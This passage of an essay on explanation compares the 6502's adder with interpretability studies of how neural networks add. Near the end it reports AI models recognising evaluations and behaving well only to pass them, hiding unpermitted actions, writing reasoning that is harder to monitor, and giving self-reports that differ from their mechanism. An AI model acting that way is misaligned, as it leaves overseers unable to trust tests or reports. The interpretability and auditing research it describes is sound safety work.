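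Participants rated their understanding of the items lower after trying to explain them than before. They overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta, so general overconfidence can't be the whole explanation. In *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024) found this illusion of understanding again for devices, in three studies with a total of 607 participants.

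One possible cause is that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone who asks "How does this work?" while connecting a phone to a wireless speaker probably wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. Similarly, a programmer who has used the 6502's ADC instruction for years might feel sure they know how the chip adds until someone asks about the carries.

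*The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that we should take seriously the possibility that scientists, too, have the illusion of understanding things more deeply than they do. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* adds that people may feel they know whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI system. If so, the illusion will grow as answers become easier to get.

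### Tests of what a person can do

It is safer to test whether an explanation lets someone do something they couldn't do before. The table gives four such tests for the 6502's adder, though someone could pass each one without understanding how the adder works.

| Test | Task | How to pass without understanding the adder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Predict an output | Say what the chip gives for 45 + 27 | Know arithmetic |
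| Predict the effect of a change | Say what it gives if the carry into the 16s column is always 0 | Run a simulator, or remember the case |
| Repair a fault | Make a chip that gives 56 give 72 again | Replace the whole chip |
| Build a replacement part | Make a circuit that can take the adder's place | Copy every transistor |

Building a replacement is the most demanding task, but people can succeed at it without understanding how the original works. An engineer who installs a lookahead adder has shown that they know what the part must do, but not that they know how the original did it. People could also produce a working copy by tracing the polygons on the chip's surface, without knowing that it adds. People who do understand a system can also fail these tests. Repair was Lazebnik's standard for biologists, but a programmer who can explain exactly why the answer is 56 may be unable to make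 a repair because they can't solder.

Predicting the effect of a change is probably the best single test, as long as the examiner chooses the change after hearing the person's explanation and doesn't let them use a simulator. People who agree on every ordinary sum may disagree about the effect of a change, as the three engineers did with the adder.

### Do explanations help people predict AI models?

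Researchers who study explanations of AI models use similar tests, and call success at them simulatability. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes two kinds of test that Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal distinguished in 2020. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees the input, the output and the explanation, and predicts the output for an altered input. Counterfactual simulation changes only the input and nothing inside the model, so it is closer to predicting another sum than to predicting what happens when somebody cuts a wire.

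Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested how well 28 volunteers could predict the answers of GPT-4, by then an old language model. The volunteers saw its answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and predicted its answer to an altered version, such as one about a sports car. In a second round they also read the model's explanation of its first answer. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

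Hong and Roth consider this a modest improvement. With 700 questions in each round, it is about 14 more correct predictions, which could easily be due to chance or practice. The rise in confidence is far larger and looks very much like the illusion of explanatory depth. Explanations seemed to help when they stated a rule that applied directly to the new question. At other times they were persuasive but irrelevant. One volunteer read that mail carriers have a less dangerous job than some other workers, and inferred that the model would call police work dangerous.

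Earlier researchers also tested explanations on people, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) notes that such studies are hard to scale. Many researchers therefore have a second AI model make the predictions. When Hong and Roth did this, explanations raised accuracy by about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one, compared with two points for the volunteers. On the questions the volunteers answered, the AI's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with about 50% for coin flips. Results from an AI simulator are therefore a poor guide to how much explanations will help people.

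An explanation can also make predictions worse. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* mentions a 2025 study of longer generated texts in which explanations helped more on skill-based tasks than on knowledge-based ones. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), researchers trained two language models to explain their own unusual behaviour and mistakes, then tested the explanations on five AI simulators. The explanations helped the weak simulators but misled the strong ones, because the claims in them were specific and confident but often wrong.

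All these explanations were the models' own words, not descriptions of their weights. The results give reason to be wary of fluent explanations, but they don't measure how much a person would gain from an accurate account of a model's mechanism.

### Accounts that only a machine can follow

AI systems can also analyse how hardware works. *HWRE-Bench* (2026) reports a pilot in which two AI agents analysed three hardware designs that they had not produced. Obfuscating the designs had no clear effect, but with four to ten valid runs per condition, the researchers could have detected only a large one. If such agents improve, they may explain a chip's workings correctly but in a way that no person can follow, and people disagree about whether that would count as an explanation.

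An account too large for a person to hold in memory could arguably still be a satisfactory explanation, because the limits of human memory are a fact about people, not about chips. *The Flatland Fallacy*, an essay on psychology, warns against letting the limits of our minds restrict what science produces. On Salmon's view, as Lloyd and Anderson describe it, the explanation is the state of affairs itself, and the words only communicate it. And if complexity depends on the reader, as Gauderis and colleagues hold, an account that overwhelms an engineer might be simple for a machine.

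The opposing argument is that an explanation is always for somebody. In *The Pragmatic Character of Explanation*, the philosopher Peter Achinstein argues that even van Fraassen's theory isn't really pragmatic. An answer can pass van Fraassen's tests by being probable, favouring the topic and beating its rivals, and still be a million pages long. Achinstein ties explaining to trying to make something understandable to an audience. An account that no person can follow would then explain nothing to people, even if a machine could use it. Another worry, a practical one, is that somebody who has to decide whether to trust a chip but can't follow the account of it must instead trust the machine that wrote the account.

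The netlist compresses nothing, so it isn't an explanation even though a simulator handles it perfectly. This answers the further objection that, if a machine reader were enough, the netlist would already be an explanation. An account could save a machine work, as knowing about ripple carry shortens the proof that the adder works, and still be too long for a person to follow.

The philosopher Peter Railton offers a way to connect such an account to a human reader. According to Lloyd and Anderson, he imagines an ideal text that contains everything relevant to an event, and counts a statement as explanatory to the extent that it reduces our uncertainty about the text's contents. Nobody has to read the whole text. For example, an engineer could ask the machine why the score is 72 rather than 71, and the machine could answer that both inputs to the adder's 1s column are 1. The engineer can then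 hold one input at 0, run the addition again and see whether the answer is 71.

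## Explaining what a trained neural network does

Neural networks can learn to add from examples, so addition is a good task for comparing a trained network with the 6502. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2023) studies a one-layer transformer that had learned addition modulo 113. In this arithmetic the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again at 0, so 100 + 30 is 17 (130 minus 113). The 6502's adder works the same way, but returns to 0 after 255.

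There are 12,769 pairs of numbers to add. The researchers trained the network on 30% of them, and it soon memorised those while still getting the others wrong. Much later in training, it began to get the others right. It could not have done this from stored answers alone, because most of the sums were not in its training data.

### Five clocks with 113 hours

On a 113-hour clock, you can add 30 to 100 by starting the hand at 100 and moving it forward 30 hours, past the top to 17. The network had learned to do something similar on five clocks at once. Each clock shows the number *a* by pointing its hand at the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and *k* is a whole number that differs from clock to clock. When *k* is 1, the numbers go round the dial in order. This network's values of *k* were 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, so its clocks arranged the numbers in five other orders.

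A hand at the angle *wa* points to the position (cos *wa*, sin *wa*), and the network stores its inputs as coordinates of this kind. It then combines them according to two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos *wa* cos *wb* − sin *wa* sin *wb*

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin *wa* cos *wb* + cos *wa* sin *wb*

Finally, it gives every possible answer *c*, from 0 to 112, the score

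score(*c*) = sum of cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) over the five values of *w*

and picks the answer with the highest score. A cosine is never more than 1, and it reaches 1 only when the angle is a whole number of turns. For 100 + 30 and *c* = 17, *a* + *b* − *c* is 113, which makes every angle a whole number of turns, so the score is 5.

| Possible answer to 100 + 30 | Score from the clock with *k* = 14 | Score from all five clocks |
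| --- | --- | --- |
| 17 | 1.000 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.712 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 0.998 | 1.40 |
| 33 | 0.994 | 2.59 |

A single clock would be barely enough if the network made no errors. But 14 × 8 is 112, so changing the answer by 8 turns the hand almost once round, and 25 scores nearly as well as the correct answer, 17. On the other clocks, different wrong answers score nearly as well. With all five clocks, the best wrong answers are 1 and 33, and both score far below 17. The table gives the clocks equal weight, while the real network weighted them slightly unequally.

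Nanda and colleagues had several kinds of evidence for this account. The stored inputs varied in regular waves, as the account requires. The network produces more than 1.4 million scores, one for each possible answer to each pair of inputs, and the formula accounted for 95% of their variation using only five adjustable numbers, one for each frequency. The network got worse when the researchers removed any of the five frequencies, and slightly better when they removed everything else. In Marr's terms, the account explains the algorithm, and it covers every sum the network can be given. It left open how the neurons multiply cosines, given that a neuron can only add up its inputs and apply a simple function.

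### The pizza

Later the same year, Ziqian Zhong and colleagues reported in *The Clock and the Pizza* that some networks learn modular addition in another way. These networks also place each number on a circle, but they then take the midpoint between the two inputs. Midpoints for pairs with the same sum all lie on one line through the centre, so the lines divide the disc like cuts in a pizza. From the midpoint, the network can work out the score

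|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

for each circle. The second factor is the same as before and peaks at the right answer. The first depends on how far apart the inputs are. When they are almost opposite each other on the circle, the midpoint is close to the centre and says very little about the sum.

The three sums below all equal 17 modulo 113. The table shows the score each algorithm would give to 17 on the circle with *k* = 14.

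| Sum | Clock | Pizza |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 65 + 65 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 100 + 30 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| 67 + 63 | 1.00 | 0.01 |

A pizza network has to rely on its other circles to add 67 and 63, but it can still get every sum right. Like ripple carry and lookahead, the two algorithms can therefore give the same answers, but their scores differ. A formula with a fixed weight for each circle could account for at most 8/π², or about 81%, of the variation in an ideal pizza network's scores. It accounted for 95% in the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, so that network must have been much closer to a clock.

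Zhong and colleagues found that the choice of algorithm depended on design details such as the network's width, and that some networks ran two algorithms at once. So finding numbers arranged in a circle is not enough to show how a network adds. In 2024 Chun Hei Yip and colleagues explained the missing step for pizza networks. Each neuron contributes something like one thin strip in an estimate of the area under a curve, and with enough strips the total comes close to the formula.

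### 36 + 59 in Claude

A language model learns to add as a by-product of learning to predict text, and its addition shares layers with everything else it does. In March 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "36+59=". The researchers replaced the model's neurons with features from a second network, similar to a sparse autoencoder, and traced how each feature influenced later ones.

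Researchers found that the network adds two numbers along parallel paths. One path estimates the sum from the approximate sizes of the two numbers. Another uses only the last digits, and contains features that respond to a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 and promote answers ending in 5. Neither path would be enough by itself, but any ten consecutive numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, so if the first path narrows the answer to between 88 and 97, the second identifies it as 95.

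On the 6502, 6 + 9 would affect the next column through a carry. In Claude, the last-digit path doesn't have to pass anything on, because the rough estimate already uses both whole numbers. The two designs should also fail differently. If Claude's rough estimate were ten too low, the answer would be 85, with the last digit still correct.

The researchers also found the features for 6 and 9 active in text with no plus sign, such as citations where the model has to work out a journal's year from its volume number. This is good evidence that the path is a general mechanism. Still, the account explains much less than the one for modular addition. It describes only part of an algorithm, and only for short sums that the model answers immediately. The replacement features reproduce the model's activations only approximately, and the tracing takes each head's attention pattern as given. Anthropic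 said that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, and even then captured only a fraction of the computation.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it answered that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. A person who followed these steps would get the right answer, so the report is behaviourally faithful, but it doesn't describe the paths that the researchers found. They explain the mismatch by saying that the model learned to describe addition from people's descriptions of it, and separately learned to do it. The report might be true if Claude wrote out the columns before answering, because the written carry would then become part of its input and could affect what it wrote next.

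A model that wrongly reports how it does addition may still report other things about itself correctly. An October 2025 paper in the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, Anthropic's collection of interpretability research, found some evidence of introspection. Researchers planted the activation pattern for a known concept in a model and asked whether it noticed anything. The best model detected and named the concept about one time in five. Luck can't explain that rate, but it is far too low to justify accepting a model's account of its own workings without checking its internals.

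### Fourteen months in Llama

When asked what month is six months after August, Llama 3.1 8B adds 6 to August's number, 8, to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) reports this result, which ruled out the guess that the model turns a circle of months by six places. That guess was natural because earlier studies had found that models arrange the months in a circle, and small networks add on circles.

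Interchange interventions showed that the model adds the month and the number in layer 18. When the researchers swapped in the month from another question just before that layer's neurons acted, the model's answer changed as predicted more than 95% of the time. Just after those neurons had acted, swapping the month mostly failed, but swapping in the other question's answer worked. At that position, the researchers could not reliably find a circle of months until layers 22 to 25.

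The researchers then swapped states between tasks. When they put the state from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February", about as often as it normally gets such questions right. When they put the state from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum, the model answered 14, or sometimes 114. Swaps in this direction produced the predicted number, or that number plus 100, more than 60% of the time, and never produced a month.

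The model does use circles, but they represent ordinary decimal numbers and have lengths of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The number 14 is at position 0 on the circle of length 2 and position 4 on the circle of length 5. Together, these positions determine the last digit, since 4 is the only even digit that leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 5. All six lengths divide 100, so 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle, which fits the unexpected appearance of 114. The researchers suggest that Llama doesn't need to track hundreds when the question is about months.

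Just 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in layer 18, do this addition for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. They form separate groups, and each group computes the sum for one circle length. Claude may do something similar, with the short circles giving the last digit and the long ones the rough size. But the two studies used different models and methods, and nobody has shown that the algorithms match.

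An earlier group had found a carry in the same model that passed its swaps but was probably a parasite feature, so successful swaps need other evidence to support them. Feucht and colleagues provide some. They located the relevant directions separately for each task, but swaps between tasks still worked. They also learned the circles from plain addition and used them to change answers about months. Moving the sum for "four months after March" from 7 to 6 changed the answer from July to June. However, they had to make the change ten times as strong as the model's own signal, which suggests that other parts of the model also influence the answer.

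This account, too, is mainly about the algorithm, though it includes a short list of the neurons that carry out the central step. The model answers 82% of month questions correctly when the number of months is 12 or less. The account doesn't yet explain how the later layers turn 14 into February, but it does show that many of the mistakes happen in that step. When the model got a month question wrong, such as "twenty months after October", a swap into a plain sum showed that it had the right total (30 in this example) in 63% of cases.

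### Does every network have an account that a person can follow?

These successes all concern addition, which people already understood. Two years after his study of the 6502, Kording co-wrote *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019), which argues that networks trained on harder tasks may have no compact description. Lillicrap and Kording point out that fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects. After training, it has millions of weights, and nobody can say how it tells a cat from a dog. They conclude that what we understand is the recipe, meaning the network's architecture, its training objective, the rule that adjusts its weights and the source of its training data.

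Their argument depends on three premises. One is that understanding requires a compact description, which fits the earlier comparison between the addition rule and a table of all the sums. But Lillicrap and Kording want a description of the entire network, in a language that would let people write a working network without training it. This is a very demanding standard, though the account of modular addition comes close to meeting it. In 2023 the physicist Andrey Gromov wrote down formulas for the weights of a simple network that adds in this way. Nobody can do this for a language model, but someone can explain one of a model's mistakes without being able to write its weights.

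The second premise is that networks with human-like abilities can't be compressed much. Lillicrap and Kording support it by comparing noughts and crosses with Go. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, but three rules are enough to never lose. Go has perhaps 10¹⁶⁰⁰ reasonably likely games, and centuries of instruction books have not reduced good play to a few rules. The number of games is poor evidence for the premise, because the eight-row rule can add any pair of 3,000-bit numbers, and there are more than 10¹⁶⁰⁰ such pairs. The failure of the instruction books is better evidence, and so is the finding that nobody could readily compress networks for a standard image-recognition test below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, even when the result didn't have to be readable by people.

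The best support for this premise comes from the facts people know. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that clowns often hold them and that a red one appears in a famous song. No short formula implies these facts, so a network that can reproduce them has to store them somehow. But the explanation of how a network uses its facts can be short even when the list of facts is long. Llama needs twelve separate facts to number the months, but the same small group of neurons does addition for all of them. Similarly, the data stored in a 6502 program can be arbitrarily irregular without any change to the instruction set.

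This example would probably not trouble Lillicrap and Kording. They accept that people can build good models where the world itself is simple, such as of the reflex that steadies our eyes when we move our heads. Addition is also simple, so finding a compact mechanism for it in a large network doesn't show that the network's mechanisms for recognizing dogs or identifying what makes a paragraph persuasive are compact too.

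The third premise is that the recipe gives the understanding we need. The recipe does help with some questions. A network can recognise dogs because its training data included labelled pictures of dogs, and somebody who wants a better network will learn more from the recipe than from the weights. But the same recipe can produce different networks. Nanda and colleagues' training procedure produces networks that use different frequencies when it starts from different random weights, so the recipe can't explain why one network uses frequency 14 rather than 15. It also can't show that Llama's mistakes about months tend to arise after the addition step.

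Ayonrinde and Jaburi expect the opposite. Under their Principle of Explanatory Optimism, people can understand the algorithms in networks that generalise. They reason that a network that succeeds on new inputs must have picked up some regularity in its training data. Regularities make shorter descriptions possible, and good explanations are short descriptions of that kind. In their view, the network therefore already contains an implicit explanation, which researchers have to extract.

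The first step is sound, because the modular addition network could not have answered thousands of unseen sums without finding some structure in them. The step from a short description to one that people understand is weak. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves raise the objection that a zip file is a compressed version of a document but is no easier to read. Networks may also rely on concepts that are not obvious to people.

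Another problem is that a network's structure may consist of many separate parts. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, published in 2025, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues concluded that several language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of neurons that each respond to a simple pattern, such as a result within a certain range. A person can understand each heuristic and still find the collection hard to follow. Feucht and colleagues cite this work and sort their 28 neurons into a few groups with a common purpose, so some of these collections may be more organized than they first appear. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's project depends on their principle, so it is important to know whether the principle is true, but this dependence isn't evidence for it.

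Some recent evidence supports the optimists. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers were wrong to think that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7% of a model's neurons by its most generous measure. Counting each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, he tentatively estimates that about 90% in Qwen3-32B, a newer model, have one main function and only 2–4% make no sense yet. He admits that these figures depend on how much variety one allows within a single function. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises a companion study, which found that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of model raised its prediction error by only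 2.9%.

If these results hold up, networks are much easier to interpret than most researchers believed. But knowing what each neuron responds to is like having a netlist with every gate labeled. Qwen3-32B has more than a million neurons, and correct labels for all of them would not be enough to explain how the model plans a reply.

Neither side has shown that its view holds for networks in general, and perhaps neither view does. Lillicrap and Kording allow that people may one day understand a trained network or prove that they can't, or that only a more intelligent machine may understand one. It seems more useful to ask the question about one behaviour at a time. The answer is yes for modular addition, partly yes for months in Llama, and unknown for most of what language models do.

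### What interpretability teams now aim for

In December 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it had given up the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) write that progress towards that goal had disappointed them, and that useful results had come from "highly-incomplete but useful understanding of models". They don't rule out that the more ambitious work could succeed with more time.

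The team now judges a method by whether it helps with a task that has a measurable result, mainly because of its experience with sparse autoencoders. The researchers spent much of 2024 improving how accurately these tools rebuild a network's activations, but could not say what a better score meant. They learned more by testing a prediction. If the features the autoencoders found were the network's real concepts, a classifier built from them should handle unfamiliar data better, and it mostly didn't.

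Their example of useful work is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that goes against its developers' intentions, had dropped to 0% in the company's standard tests. The model had become good at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in its activations that represents being tested. When they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. They did this without explaining how the model recognises a test or decides how to respond.

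One commenter on the announcement objected that important discoveries usually come from curiosity. Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would be useful, and might have worked on something else if they had needed to show a use within ten years. The DeepMind team leaves room for exploratory research, but wants it to start in a promising setting and be tested regularly. The results from the 6502, which were orderly but uninformative, give some support for insisting on tests.

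Anthropic's team had been the best-known advocate of full understanding. A year after DeepMind's announcement, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change. The team had mainly aimed to break models into interpretable components and show how these produce behaviour. It now concentrates on work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on basic research into how models think and generalise, at more than one level of description.

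Lindsey gives reasons for studying a model's activations that have little to do with whether full understanding is possible. Developers have relied on reading the reasoning that models write before answering. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. If models write out less of their thinking, someone has to look for it in the activations. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide actions they were not allowed to take, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" at the time.

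The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, still wants something close to a guarantee, but its explanations are meant for an algorithm. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes a plan to watch for structure as it forms in the model during training and turn it into advice that the algorithm would use to estimate how often the model will fail catastrophically. The developers would then train the model further to lower that estimate. No person would have to understand the advice, so this plan could work even if explanatory optimism is false.

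### What a partial account is good for

A partial account is most useful for finding a fault. To explain why a score is 56, an engineer has to trace one broken wire and can ignore most of the chip. Similarly, someone who wanted to improve Llama's answers about months would know to work on the conversion, not the addition, even though the rest of the model is still unexplained.

It also helps if other evidence can confirm the fault. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to describe an activation pattern in words and another to rebuild the pattern from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested without saying so. Training rewards accurate rebuilding but doesn't directly reward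 true descriptions, so a fluent description could be wrong. The researchers therefore treated the descriptions as leads and checked them by other methods.

Predicting behaviour requires a more complete account, because the unexplained parts may matter on a new input. The formula for modular addition predicts the network's answer to every sum it can receive. The account of 36 + 59 supports a prediction about 46 + 29, whose numbers have the same last digits and similar sizes. It gives much less reason for confidence about a sum of two ten-digit numbers, or one that the model works out in writing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that an explanation of a model covers a single step of prediction, while people mostly use systems in which a model runs many times, calls other programs and reads its own earlier output.

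How precise an explanation must be depends on its use. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob as saying that one can interpret a network only "at a given scale of precision". An account that captures 95% of a network's scores is enough to predict its usual answer when the best score is far ahead of the rest, but it may be useless for a rare input on which two answers are nearly tied.

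Ruling out a behaviour is the hardest of the three, because the cause could be in any part that the account omits. For example, reading the 6502's manual could not have taught anyone what the chip's undocumented instruction codes do. Neel Nanda makes the same point about deception in AI models. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes him as optimistic that interpretability can "demonstrate misalignment", but he adds that "failure to do so tells us little". Even if Cammarata is right that only 2–4% of neurons make no sense yet, a model the size of Qwen3-32B would still have tens of thousands of them.

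Ordinary testing usually misses rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous on one prompt in a million, a developer who tries 10,000 random prompts has about a 1% chance of seeing it. Compact proofs can rule out errors on every input, but so far only for small networks or single layers. The Alignment Research Center's estimates would fall between a test and a proof. They would use the structure of the learned algorithm to estimate the probability of a failure that nobody has yet observed. Winer calls this a "hoped-for pipeline", which first requires a way to make such estimates for a wide range of computations.
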